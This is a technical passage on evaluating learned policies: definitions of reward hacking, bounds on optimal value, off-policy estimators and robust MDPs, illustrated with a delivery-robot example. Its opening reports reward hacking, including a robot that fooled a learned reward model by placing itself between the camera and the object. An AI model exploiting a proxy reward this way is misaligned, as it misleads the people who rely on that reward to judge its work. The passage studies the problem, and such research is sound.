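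For the chatbot, Laidlaw and colleagues use a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true reward and one with 70 million as the proxy. The larger model is more robust but still only predicts human preferences, and they found that enough optimisation could exploit it. They therefore did not train a policy on it as an upper reference. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that fooled a learned reward model by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp.

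A second judge offers some protection against errors in the reward model. The supervised chatbot scored 16.37 on the large reward model, and the two regularised training methods raised this to 16.94 and 16.81. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o mini, another language model, the new answers beat the supervised chatbot's a median of 52.8% and 51.5% of the time. But one of the five runs of the method with the lower median won only 12%. GPT-4o mini may make some of the same errors as the reward model, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

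### Two definitions of reward hacking

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a definition of reward hacking must exclude reward functions that were never reasonable proxies. Training on the negative of the true reward, for example, lowers the true value, but nobody would call that reward hacking. The definition must also, they argue, specify how low the true value has to fall. They use the baseline to meet both requirements. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward on the baseline's states and actions, and the threshold for reward hacking is the baseline's true value. If the delivery robot's baseline is the careful policy, the threshold is 10, and the reckless policy falls below it with a true value of 8.11.

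Skalse and colleagues instead call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, whether or not training ever finds those policies. In their example, a cleaning robot earns a true reward of 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if each policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

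Proxies rarely remain unhackable once policies can be randomized. For the delivery robot, the proxy that rewards commanded speed ranks the careful, brisk and fast policies correctly, so it is unhackable on those three. However, brisk's proxy value of 15 is halfway between careful's 10 and fast's 20, while its true value is 71% of the way from careful to fast. Suppose the robot chooses at random once before each run, driving fast throughout with probability 0.6 and carefully otherwise. This mixed policy is 60% of the way from careful to fast on both scales, with a proxy value of 16 and a true value of 12.28. The proxy therefore ranks it above brisk, although brisk has the higher true value.

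Skalse and colleagues use this kind of mixture to prove that, over all policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. They prove the same for policies that choose afresh at each step. The result still holds when we consider only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. But for any finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward.

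Laidlaw and colleagues' definition misses losses in true reward that leave a policy above the baseline. With careful as the baseline, the mixed policy does not count as reward hacking, because its true reward of 12.28 is above careful's 10. Neither does a policy that reaches 13.79 during training and then falls to 10.5, even though it has lost most of its gain over the baseline. The label also depends on which baseline is chosen. If reckless is the baseline, none of the four fixed speeds can count as reward hacking.

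Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability does not account for how large a loss is or how likely training is to cause it, and they call it "arguably too strict". It also counts policies with a low proxy value and a high true value, which do little harm because training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. They suggest ignoring differences below some size and weighting policies by the chance that training reaches them. Almost every imperfect proxy is hackable in their sense, so we learn little about a particular learned policy from knowing that its proxy is hackable, but it is a reason to check the policy under the true reward before using it. The baseline threshold is the more useful definition for that check, since it requires only the sign of the improvement.

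### Policies that stand in for the optimum

For a small, known model, value iteration gives the optimal value. In larger tasks, researchers often use the best policy they have as the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy directly on the true reward in four of their tasks and treated its score as an upper limit, although other policies scored higher in one task. Policies can also beat expert scores, which is why some normalised benchmark scores are above 100.

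Any policy that someone can run gives a lower bound on the optimal value. Using a suboptimal policy as the optimum makes the shortfall look too small. If the best known policy for the robot were brisk, careful would appear to fall short by 2.71 instead of 3.79, and brisk would appear to be optimal. *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown and Smith, 2022) describes this problem for decisions such as when to store and sell natural gas. Simulating a trading rule shows what it earns, but not whether a more complex rule would earn much more. Answering that requires an upper bound on the optimal value.

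### The Bellman residual bound

The performance difference lemma provides such a bound from the learned policy's own values. Comparing the optimal policy with the learned policy gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu_{\pi^*}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The inequality holds because the weights in the occupancy measure $\mu_{\pi^*}$ add up to 1, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. So the shortfall is at most the largest one-step gain divided by $1-\gamma$. This gain is called the "Bellman residual" because it is the most by which the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation exceeds the policy's own values.

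For the careful robot, the best single departure is one fast step, which gains 0.55. The shortfall is therefore at most $0.55/0.1 = 5.5$, and the true shortfall is 3.79. For the brisk robot, one fast step gains 0.157, so the bound is 1.57 and the true shortfall is 1.08. Both bounds are too high because they count the gain in every step, but a fast robot works for only 69.0% of its discounted time. Multiplying either bound by 0.690 gives the true shortfall. For the fast policy, no departure gains anything, so the bound is zero and the policy is optimal.

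The same gain also gives a lower bound. Taking the best action once and then following the learned policy is a policy too, so the optimal value from that state is at least as high. Careful's shortfall therefore lies between 0.55 and 5.5. *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) derives both bounds from a quantity called the advantage gap function. The upper bound is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the lower bound. Computing the gap function accurately may be intractable when states and actions are continuous.

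Test runs of the learned policy alone can miss the largest gain, because the maximum must also cover states that only the optimal policy visits.

Guessing a value for each state can sometimes tighten the bound. If the right-hand side of the optimality equation, computed from the guessed values, is no higher than the guess in any state, the guess is called an upper solution. It is an upper bound on the optimal value because repeated updates can only lower it on the way to the solution. Suppose the guess is 14 for the robot's working state and 0 for its broken state. The best action in the working state is fast, which gives $2 + 0.855 \times 14 = 13.97$. This is below 14, so the optimal value is at most 14 and brisk's shortfall is at most 1.29. *UVIP* (2021) uses this principle to construct upper bounds from sampled transitions, without a known model. Its bound is exact if the policy supplied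 to it is optimal.

Some certificates measure a policy's distance from another policy instead of from the optimum. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) bounds the difference in value between a teacher policy and a student policy by a weighted sum of advantage gaps. This sum is never larger than the paper's worst-case bound. If the teacher is an expert of unknown quality, a small difference does not show how far the student falls short of the optimum. If a bound on the teacher's own shortfall is available, adding it to the bound on the difference gives a bound on the student's shortfall.

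### Bounds from a planner that sees the future

Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information relaxations and duality in stochastic dynamic programs*, obtain an upper bound by giving a planner information that no real policy has. In the simplest version, the planner knows all future random events before it acts. The calculation has three steps:

1. Draw all the random numbers for one run in advance.
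2. Find the best sequence of actions for that run, given those numbers.
3. Repeat this for many runs and average the results.

Apart from sampling error, the average cannot be below the optimal value, because the planner could always ignore the extra information and follow the optimal policy. The method is practical because step 2 involves no uncertainty and is often much easier to solve than the original problem.

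Suppose each step has a random number between 0 and 1, and the robot breaks if that number is below the breaking probability of its chosen speed. A planner that knows the numbers in advance always picks the highest safe speed for each step. It drives recklessly in 70% of steps, fast in 25%, briskly in 3% and carefully in 2%, and it never breaks down. Its average reward is 2.665 per step, so the upper bound is 26.65, almost twice the optimal value of 13.79.

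Bounds without a correction are often this loose. Balseiro and Brown (2019), in *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, attribute the problem to the high value of perfect information in many tasks. The remedy is to charge the planner for what it knows. With an estimate $\hat V$ of the state values, the charge at each step can be

$$\gamma\Big[\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\,\hat V(s')\Big],$$

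the discounted value of the next state minus its average before chance decides. *Lookahead-Bounded Q-Learning* (2020) interprets a charge of this kind as the one-step value of future information. For a policy that cannot see the future, the charges average zero, so its expected score doesn't change and the result is still an upper bound.

With brisk's values as the estimate, a planner that drives recklessly in a step known to be safe loses $0.9 \times 0.3 \times 12.71 = 3.43$, which is more than the reward of 3. If it drives fast instead, it loses only 0.57 and keeps 1.43. The planner therefore stops driving recklessly, and the upper bound falls from 26.65 to 14.15.

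| Method | Upper bound on the optimal value | Implied bound on brisk's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, no charge | 26.65 | 13.94 |
| Bellman residual of careful | 15.50 | 2.79 |
| Perfect information, charge based on careful's values | 15.32 | 2.61 |
| Bellman residual of brisk | 14.28 | 1.57 |
| Perfect information, charge based on brisk's values | 14.15 | 1.44 |
| Upper solution, guess of 14 | 14.00 | 1.29 |
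| Exact solution | 13.79 | 1.08 |

A penalty based on the optimal values would make the bound exact, but as Brown and Smith note, anyone who had those values wouldn't need a bound. They recommend using approximate values instead. A simulation that already estimates a policy's value can often produce the bound with little extra effort. The planner can also be given less information. For example, when a retailer is choosing which products to display, the planner might know how demand is distributed but not what each customer will buy. If the random numbers come from a simulator, the bound applies to the best policy in the simulator, which may differ from the best policy in the real environment.

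An upper bound on the optimum also gives a lower bound on the share of the gap closed. Suppose careful is the baseline, training produced brisk, and nobody knows a better policy. Treating brisk as the optimum gives a share of 100%. Using the upper bound of 14.15 gives $2.71/4.15$, or 65%, so the share must lie between 65% and 100%. The true share is 71%. A wide range can mean that the learned policy is poor or that the bound is loose. Recomputing the charge with better value estimates may narrow the range without changing the policy.

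## Estimating a policy's value from test runs and logged data

The robot's values were easy to compute because its breaking probabilities were known. When those probabilities are unknown, an owner has to estimate the values from test runs of the learned policy or from records of the baseline in operation. Test runs are simpler and more reliable, but they require running a policy that may be worse than the baseline.

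### Test runs

In a test run, the learned policy acts without further training while someone records the true reward. The average return over $n$ independent runs is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value. Each run has to stop eventually, and stopping too early lowers the estimate. Stopping the brisk robot after 20 steps can leave out up to 1.8 of discounted reward, but stopping it after 50 steps leaves out less than 0.1.

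To judge whether brisk beats the careful baseline, which is worth exactly 10, the owner also needs a margin of error. Hoeffding's inequality gives one that holds for any distribution of returns between known limits $a$ and $b$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \bar G - (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar G$ is the average return. Brisk's returns lie between 0 and 15. If the average happens to equal the true value of 12.71, the 95% lower bound passes 10 after 46 runs. The usual normal approximation, $\bar G - 1.645\,s/\sqrt n$ with $s$ the standard deviation, needs only 5 runs, because brisk's standard deviation is just 3.5.

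Five runs are too few here because the returns are skewed. Most brisk robots last long enough to earn nearly 15, and the average is lower only because a few break early. In 15% of samples, all five robots survive at least 20 steps. Their returns then lie between 13.2 and 15, so the sample standard deviation is small and the "95%" lower bound is above the true value. These samples alone give an error rate three times the intended 5%. The mistake does no harm here, since brisk is better than careful, but a policy with rarer breakdowns that lose more reward could pass the same test while being worse than the baseline.

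A common alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and computes the interval from the spread of their averages. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends it as the default for most comparisons, with Student's t interval where the distribution allows, but warns that the bootstrap needs more data to give tight intervals. The bootstrap can't fix the five-run sample, because all five runs were good and resampling can't add a bad one.

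### Shared random seeds

When both policies can run in a simulator, giving them the same random numbers can make the comparison more precise. Suppose the robot breaks whenever a random number between 0 and 1 is below the probability of breaking at its speed. A number below 0.02 then breaks both a brisk and a fast robot, so some of the random variation cancels when their returns are subtracted. The difference in return between fast and brisk has a standard deviation of 4.6 with shared numbers and 6.6 with separate ones. By the normal approximation, sharing reduces the number of pairs of runs needed to detect fast's true advantage of 1.08 from 103 to 49. Sharing doesn't help in comparisons with the careful baseline, because its return never varies.

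A policy can also be tuned, deliberately or not, to do well on particular seeds. The 2026 RoboEval contest for two-armed robots scored every team on the same 50 published seeds per task, and the organisers re-ran the top entries on unpublished ones. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the winning entry. Larchenko made every decision about it using fresh seeds. It scored 0.990 on his held-out seeds, 0.987 on the published ones and 0.988 on 1,000 unpublished seeds per task. These scores show no sign that it was fitted to the published set.

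### Variation between training runs

More test runs give a better estimate of one trained policy's value, but they don't show how the result would vary if someone trained again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists random initialisation, exploration, the order of the training data and the graphics processor as sources of variation, and calls a result from a single seed an anecdote.

Suppose eight training runs on the robot task produce the fast policy six times, the brisk policy once and the reckless policy once. The average value is 12.95, with a standard error of 0.70. The owner can reduce that error only by adding training runs, no matter how many times each policy is tested. An owner who wants to run a policy they already have needs to know the uncertainty over test runs. An owner who plans to retrain every month, or a researcher comparing training methods, also needs to know the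 uncertainty over training runs.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues measured this variation for five algorithms on 26 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained each algorithm 100 times, scored each trained policy over 100 episodes, and then drew small subsets of runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs, but estimating the median score precisely took 50 to 100. One algorithm that looked worse than another in the published scores may be better.

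They recommend two tools that work with fewer runs:

- The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and resists outliers better than the mean.
- The stratified bootstrap resamples training runs separately within each task. Its intervals were reliable from about ten runs, but too narrow with three.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for checking a policy against a safe baseline because it can leave out the runs that finish below the baseline. One of the eight robot runs ended in the reckless policy. The interquartile mean discards that run, so it equals 13.79, the value of the fast policy, and doesn't reflect the one-in-eight chance of finishing below the baseline. Plotting or listing every run avoids this problem.

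Fixing the training seed doesn't solve the problem either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the method might not work with other seeds, and that a given seed may favour one algorithm. They also found that some papers reported the best score reached during training while others reported the final score, and that this choice could affect the results more than the choice of algorithm. Unequal tuning has a similar effect. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which compares training methods on 114 datasets, concludes that the choice of settings can change which method performs best, and that different sets of tasks can produce conflicting rankings.

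### Importance sampling

In a hospital or an industrial plant, test runs of an unproven policy may be unacceptable. The owner then has to estimate the policy's value from logs of the baseline. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The logs must contain the true reward or enough information to compute it.

Importance sampling reweights the logged runs so that they represent the learned policy. It needs the logged actions and rewards, and the probability that each policy gave to every logged action. The weight of a run up to step $t$ is

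$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k\mid s_k)}.$$

An action that the learned policy takes twice as often as the baseline counts double. The simplest estimator multiplies each run's whole return by its final weight. A later action can't affect an earlier reward, however, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that later ratios can be dropped, which gives the per-decision estimator

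$$\hat J_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\gamma^t \rho^i_{0:t}\, r^i_t .$$

The estimate is unbiased if the baseline's probabilities are correct and the baseline has a nonzero chance of taking any action the learned policy might take, but it can have high variance. Suppose the baseline drives briskly with probability 0.1 at each step and carefully otherwise, while the learned policy always drives briskly. Each brisk step multiplies the weight by 10, and a single careful step sets it to zero. A run of 20 brisk steps would have a weight of $10^{20}$, but the chance of logging one is $10^{-20}$.

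Of 1,000 logged runs, about 100 begin with one brisk step, ten with two and one with three. The typical estimate therefore covers only the first three rewards, which are worth about 4 of brisk's value of 12.71. In about 9% of such logs, one run reaches a fourth brisk step and adds 10.9 to the estimate. The estimator is correct on average only because rare, very large overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

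The weights vary far less when the change to the policy is smaller. If the learned policy drives briskly in 20% of steps instead of 10%, the average squared weight after 20 steps is about 8. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives the effective sample size, here about 120 out of 1,000. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests effective sample size as a way to rank estimates by risk in advance.

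The same log contains the baseline's returns, so one can estimate the improvement directly by averaging $(\rho_i - 1)G_i$ over the runs, where $\rho_i$ is the weight of the whole run and $G_i$ is its return. If the learned policy is identical to the baseline, every term is zero, and so is the error. This method plays the same role for logged data as sharing random seeds does for test runs.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$ limits how much a single run can inflate the estimate. This weighted version is slightly biased, but Voloshin, Le and colleagues found it generally more accurate in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Another remedy is to replace the product of ratios with the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that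 this ratio does not depend on the length of the run. For the always-brisk policy it is only 8.6. Outside small examples the ratio is unknown, and estimating it introduces other errors.

### What a log cannot contain

If the baseline never drives briskly, we can't estimate the value of brisk driving by reweighting the log. The log would be the same whether brisk robots never break or always break on the first step. Brisk driving has a value of 15 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. A larger log doesn't narrow this range, and choosing any single figure within it requires an assumption about unlogged actions.

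*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys results that express coverage as a coefficient, which is larger when the data contain less information about the states and actions the target policy would visit. When the coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy from the data without further assumptions. When coverage is poor, Steier advises reporting an interval instead of a single estimate and collecting more data before using the policy.

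Logs of human decisions can also omit information that affected those decisions, such as something a doctor saw at the bedside but didn't record. Voloshin and colleagues note that most methods assume the logged state explains the baseline's choices. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked stronger but didn't record how they looked, the drug will seem better than it is, no matter how large the log is.

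### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation estimates the learned policy's action values by regression, so it needs no baseline probabilities. Its inputs are logged steps $(s,a,r,s')$ and the learned policy, and it works as follows:

1. Start with an estimate $\hat Q_0$ of zero everywhere.
2. For each logged step, compute the target $r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_{k-1}(s',a')$.
3. Fit a new function $\hat Q_k$ that predicts these targets from $s$ and $a$, usually by least squares.
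4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle, then average the result over starting states and the learned policy's first actions.

In step 2, the next action comes from the learned policy instead of the log, so the method can value a policy that never ran. For the robot, a table with one entry per state and action is enough. The estimate for an always-brisk robot rises from 1.5 to 2.8, then to 4.0, and approaches 12.71. The mixed baseline takes nearly 2,000 brisk steps in 1,000 logged runs of 20 steps, and each brisk step helps estimate the breaking probability, regardless of when it occurs in the run. The standard error of the value is about 0.3, so the log is more than adequate for this method, although it was almost useless for importance sampling.

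This precision depends on the form of the fitted function. If its inputs include whether the robot works but not the speed it chose, the function averages careful and brisk steps and gives every policy the baseline's value of 10.31, no matter how much data is used. A neural network fails less obviously, by extrapolating to actions that are rare in the log, and each round of fitting carries these errors into the next set of targets.

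Extreme rewards also cause problems for least squares. In a simulation with very heavy-tailed rewards, *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compares least squares with a method that estimates quantiles of the return. Over 400 trials, all the quantile-based estimates of the mean fell within 0.2 of zero, but a notable share of the least-squares estimates did not.

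### Doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimator starts from fitted values and uses importance sampling only to correct them. Its inputs are those of both methods:

$$\hat J_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big\{\hat V(s^i_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\rho^i_{0:t}\big[r^i_t + \gamma\hat V(s^i_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s^i_t,a^i_t)\big]\Big\}.$$

The term in square brackets is how much better one logged step turned out than $\hat Q$ predicted. If $\hat Q$ is exact, these terms average zero. If $\hat Q$ is wrong, they remove its bias, provided that $\hat Q$ was fitted on separate data and the weights are correct. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is protected against errors in either the fitted values or the baseline probabilities, but not in both at once.

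The correction can still have a huge variance, even when the estimator uses the exact values of the always-brisk policy. The surprise is then +0.23 when a brisk step succeeds and −11.2 when the robot breaks. If a logged robot breaks on its third consecutive brisk step, its weight is 1,000, and in a log of 1,000 runs this one breakdown lowers the estimate by 9.1. Fitted Q evaluation would have treated it as one breakdown among about 40.

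The combined estimator can also do worse than plain or weighted importance sampling when $\hat Q$ is badly specified, as Kallus and Uehara (2019) show in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a compromise called MAGIC, which blends estimates that apply importance weights for different numbers of steps before relying on fitted values.

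### The learned policy's own critic

Many training methods already produce a value estimate, called the critic, but there are two reasons not to report it as the policy's value.

The critic estimates the reward used in training, so even a perfect critic would report the reckless robot's proxy value of 30.

Training on the true reward removes that error but leaves a selection effect. The policy favours actions that the critic rates highly, and some of those ratings are high by mistake. If 20 policies are all worth 10 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate will average about 11.9. The effect also accumulates inside a critic, because the inflated value of the next state enters the target for the current one. If picking the best-looking action overstates the value by 0.1 at every step, the total overstatement at $\gamma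 = 0.9$ reaches 1. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* describes the general problem as an optimistic bias in evaluating any policy on the same sample used to fit it.

The remedy is to evaluate a policy on data that was not used to derive it. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) derives its policies from one dataset and estimates their values on another. The bias returns if someone evaluates many policies on the second dataset and reports the highest estimate, so the final estimate should come from data that was not used to choose the policy either.

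A critic can still be useful during training if it is checked against actual returns. Larchenko multiplies changes in the critic's value by

$$\alpha = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(G,\hat V)}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat V)},$$

the slope of a regression of actual returns $G$ on predicted ones. If the predictions are unrelated to the returns, $\alpha$ is zero and the critic has no influence. But a critic that is 5 too high everywhere can still have a slope of 1. The constant cancels when training compares two states, but not when someone reports the value of a policy.

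### How the estimators compare

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 estimators in eight environments and took the true values from 10,000 test runs of each policy. MAGIC combined with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best estimator in 30.0% of conditions, compared with 23.7% for fitted Q evaluation alone and 4.7% for the recommended form of importance sampling. No method was consistently the best. Lengthening the runs made estimates about ten times less accurate, while a comparable increase in the difference between the two policies made them 100 times less accurate. In the Atari racing game Enduro, none of the regression-based methods clearly beat reporting the baseline's average return, which assumes no improvement.

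Newer results show the same instability. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten policies of different quality on each of three simulated locomotion tasks. The first three columns below show how well each method ranked the ten policies, where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. The last three show the normalised return lost by running the method's top-rated policy instead of the best one.

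| Estimator | Hopper, rank | Walker2d, rank | HalfCheetah, rank | Hopper, loss | Walker2d, loss | HalfCheetah, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.03 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Importance sampling | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Doubly robust | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Learned simulator | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
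| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.11 | <0.01 | 0.08 |

The doubly robust estimator ranks policies well on Hopper but nearly in reverse order on HalfCheetah, and a user could not have known this from the log alone. STITCH-OPE, which generates short segments of synthetic experience and joins them into full runs, is the most consistent, but this comparison comes from the paper that introduced it. Even a good ranking doesn't show whether the top policy beats the baseline, so the user also needs an estimate of the policy's value, with an uncertainty interval.

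### Intervals that use synthetic data

Synthetic runs from a learned simulator can fill gaps in a log, but they carry the simulator's errors. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, propose two ways to build intervals that allow for those errors. The method for a policy's average value, DR-PPI, has four steps:

1. Split the log in half and train a simulator on one half.
2. Run the learned policy in the simulator and average the returns.
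3. For each real run in the other half, take its importance-weighted return and subtract the average simulated return from the same starting state. Add the mean of these differences to the simulated average.
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results. Their estimated variances give a normal-approximation interval.

Step 3 corrects the simulator with real data, just as the doubly robust estimator corrects fitted values. The table shows the widths of nominal 95% intervals on four tasks. The last task uses hospital records of potassium doses.

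| Task | True value | Importance sampling, bootstrap | Same, with synthetic runs added uncorrected | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | −428.51 | 1,982 | 50, misses the true value | 1,918 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.56 | 1.48 | 0.007, misses | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,975.75 | 272 | 142, misses | 282 |
| Potassium doses | 0.746 | 1.09 | 0.007, misses | 1.19 |

Adding synthetic runs without a correction produces narrow intervals around the wrong number. Over 25 to 50 repetitions per task, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, but they are not much narrower than importance sampling's, and on two tasks they are wider. Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever of the two is narrower, but choosing between two 95% intervals after seeing them can reduce coverage to as low as 90%.

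The second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a single starting state, which suits an owner who requires improvement in every state. On HalfCheetah its interval was 40 wide, compared with 190 for an earlier method. Its coverage was 92% on two of the four tasks, slightly below the nominal 95%.

Both methods assume that the baseline has some chance of taking any action the learned policy might take, and their guarantees require knowing the baseline's action probabilities. In the inventory task, the baseline chose each of 11 actions about 9% of the time. When Mandyam and colleagues shifted the assumed probabilities of ten of these actions by 2 percentage points each, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 82%. A clinic that has to estimate its baseline from records could easily make errors of this size.

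Even a valid interval may be too wide to settle the comparison. On HalfCheetah, the lower end of DR-PPI's interval lies about 141 below the estimate, which is about 7% of the policy's value. A learned policy could pass a test based on this interval only if its estimated value exceeded the baseline's by at least that much. In the inventory task, the required margin is 959, more than twice the size of the policy's value.

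## Worst-case value when the environment or the outcome is uncertain

An estimate from test runs or logs measures a policy's average performance in the environment that produced the data. A system's owner who expects conditions to change, or who can't tolerate a single bad run, may want to compare policies by their worst case instead. "Worst case" has several meanings, and each gives a different value.

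### Four different minima

At its breaking probability of 0.02, the brisk policy has a value of 12.71. The table shows how this value changes depending on what may go wrong.

| What may vary | Worst figure |
|---|---|
| Breaking probability, between 0 and 0.04 | 11.03 |
| Luck in a single run | 1.5 |
| Starting state | 0 |
| Training run | 8.11 |

The 11.03 is an average over runs in the least favourable environment, while the 1.5 is the return of a single run in which the robot breaks on its first step. By this second measure, careful scores 10, reckless 3, fast 2 and brisk 1.5, so reckless ranks above brisk. The ranking does not account for how often the robot breaks on its first step, which is 30% of runs for reckless and only 2% for brisk.

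A broken robot earns nothing under any policy, so the minimum value over starting states is 0 for all four policies and can't be used to rank them. In the five-cell corridor, the value of the worst cell differs between policies, so the minimum does give a ranking there.

The figure of 8.11 is the value of the reckless policy, which one of the eight training runs in the earlier example produced.

### Robust Markov decision processes

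A robust MDP replaces the single transition function of an ordinary MDP with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones, called the uncertainty set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites two papers from 2005 for this model, and Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces it back to 1973. A policy's worst-case value is

$$J_{\mathcal P}(\pi) = \min_{P \in \mathcal P} J_P(\pi),$$

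where $J_P(\pi)$ is its ordinary value under the transition function $P$.

Suppose the owner knows only a range for each speed's breaking probability. Value falls as that probability rises, so the upper end of each range gives the worst case.

| Policy | Possible breaking probability | Best-case value | Value at the earlier probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
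| Brisk | 0 to 0.04 | 15 | 12.71 | 11.03 |
| Fast | 0 to 0.12 | 20 | 13.79 | 9.62 |
| Reckless | 0.1 to 0.5 | 15.79 | 8.11 | 5.45 |

Brisk is the robust choice because it beats the careful baseline by at least 1.03 for every probability in the range. Fast is optimal at the earlier probabilities but could do worse than the baseline.

Fast loses partly because the owner knows less about it. Uncertainty sets often consist of all transition probabilities within some distance of an estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) uses the $\ell_1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. With only two outcomes, breaking or not, this is twice the difference in breaking probability, so brisk's range contains everything within an $\ell_1$ distance of 0.04 from its estimate. Hoeffding's inequality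 gives ranges about as wide as the three used here from roughly 6,000 logged brisk steps, 490 fast steps and 60 reckless steps, with 95% confidence that all three contain the true probabilities.

If the uncertainty set contains the true transition function with probability 95%, a policy's true value is at least its worst-case value with probability at least 95%. Grand-Clément states this for the best robust policy, but it holds for all policies at once, because no policy's worst-case value can exceed its true value when the set contains the true transition function. Choosing the policy with the highest worst-case value from a long list therefore doesn't introduce the selection bias that affects ordinary estimates.

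The robust Bellman equation for a given policy adds a minimum to the ordinary one:

$$V(s) = \min_{P \in \mathcal P} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

For brisk it becomes $V = 1.5 + 0.9 \times 0.96\,V$, which gives 11.03. To find the best robust policy, we put a maximum over policies in front of the minimum. Using 11.03 for the working state, the worst-case action values are 10.93 for careful, 11.03 for brisk, 10.74 for fast and 7.96 for reckless. Brisk has the highest value, and it matches the 11.03 we started with, so brisk solves the equation.

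### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation takes a separate minimum in each state. The result is the true worst-case value only if the transition probabilities that are worst in each state can all occur in the same environment. Researchers describe the minimum as the move of an imaginary opponent, "nature", and distinguish two kinds of set:

- In an s-rectangular set, nature's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choice in any other state.
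- In an sa-rectangular set, nature also chooses separately for each action within a state.

The robot's ranges form an sa-rectangular set, because brisk, fast and reckless can have any combination of breaking probabilities within them.

Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. Grand-Clément rewrites the evaluation of a fixed policy as an ordinary MDP in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities and receives the negative of the original reward. The usual methods then apply, and each sweep of value iteration still multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. A single environment in the set is also the worst for that policy from every starting state. At least one optimal robust policy is deterministic if the set is sa-rectangular, but the optimal policy may have to randomise if the set is only s-rectangular.

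These properties can fail when one unknown quantity affects several states. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, an unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two starting states, and only the first reward counts. In the first state the better action earns $1-p$ on average. In the second state one action earns 0 and the other earns $2p-1$.

A state-by-state minimum assumes $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second. It recommends the action worth 0 in the second state and guarantees an average of 0. But $p$ is the same number in both states. Choosing the second state's two actions with equal probability earns $p-\tfrac12$ there. If runs start equally often in each state, the average is

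$$\tfrac12\left[(1-p) + (p-\tfrac12)\right] = \tfrac14$$

for every $p$. If all runs start in the second state, however, the action worth 0 guarantees more. No policy is then best from every starting state, although an ordinary MDP always has one. The shortfall from a robust optimum can therefore be negative in some states.

For general sets of possible environments, computing even one fixed policy's worst-case value is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in all cases. Grand-Clément proves this with a network where only one place earns a reward. The worst environment delays the return to that place for as long as possible. Finding the longest delay requires determining whether some route visits every place exactly once before returning, which is the NP-hard Hamiltonian cycle problem.

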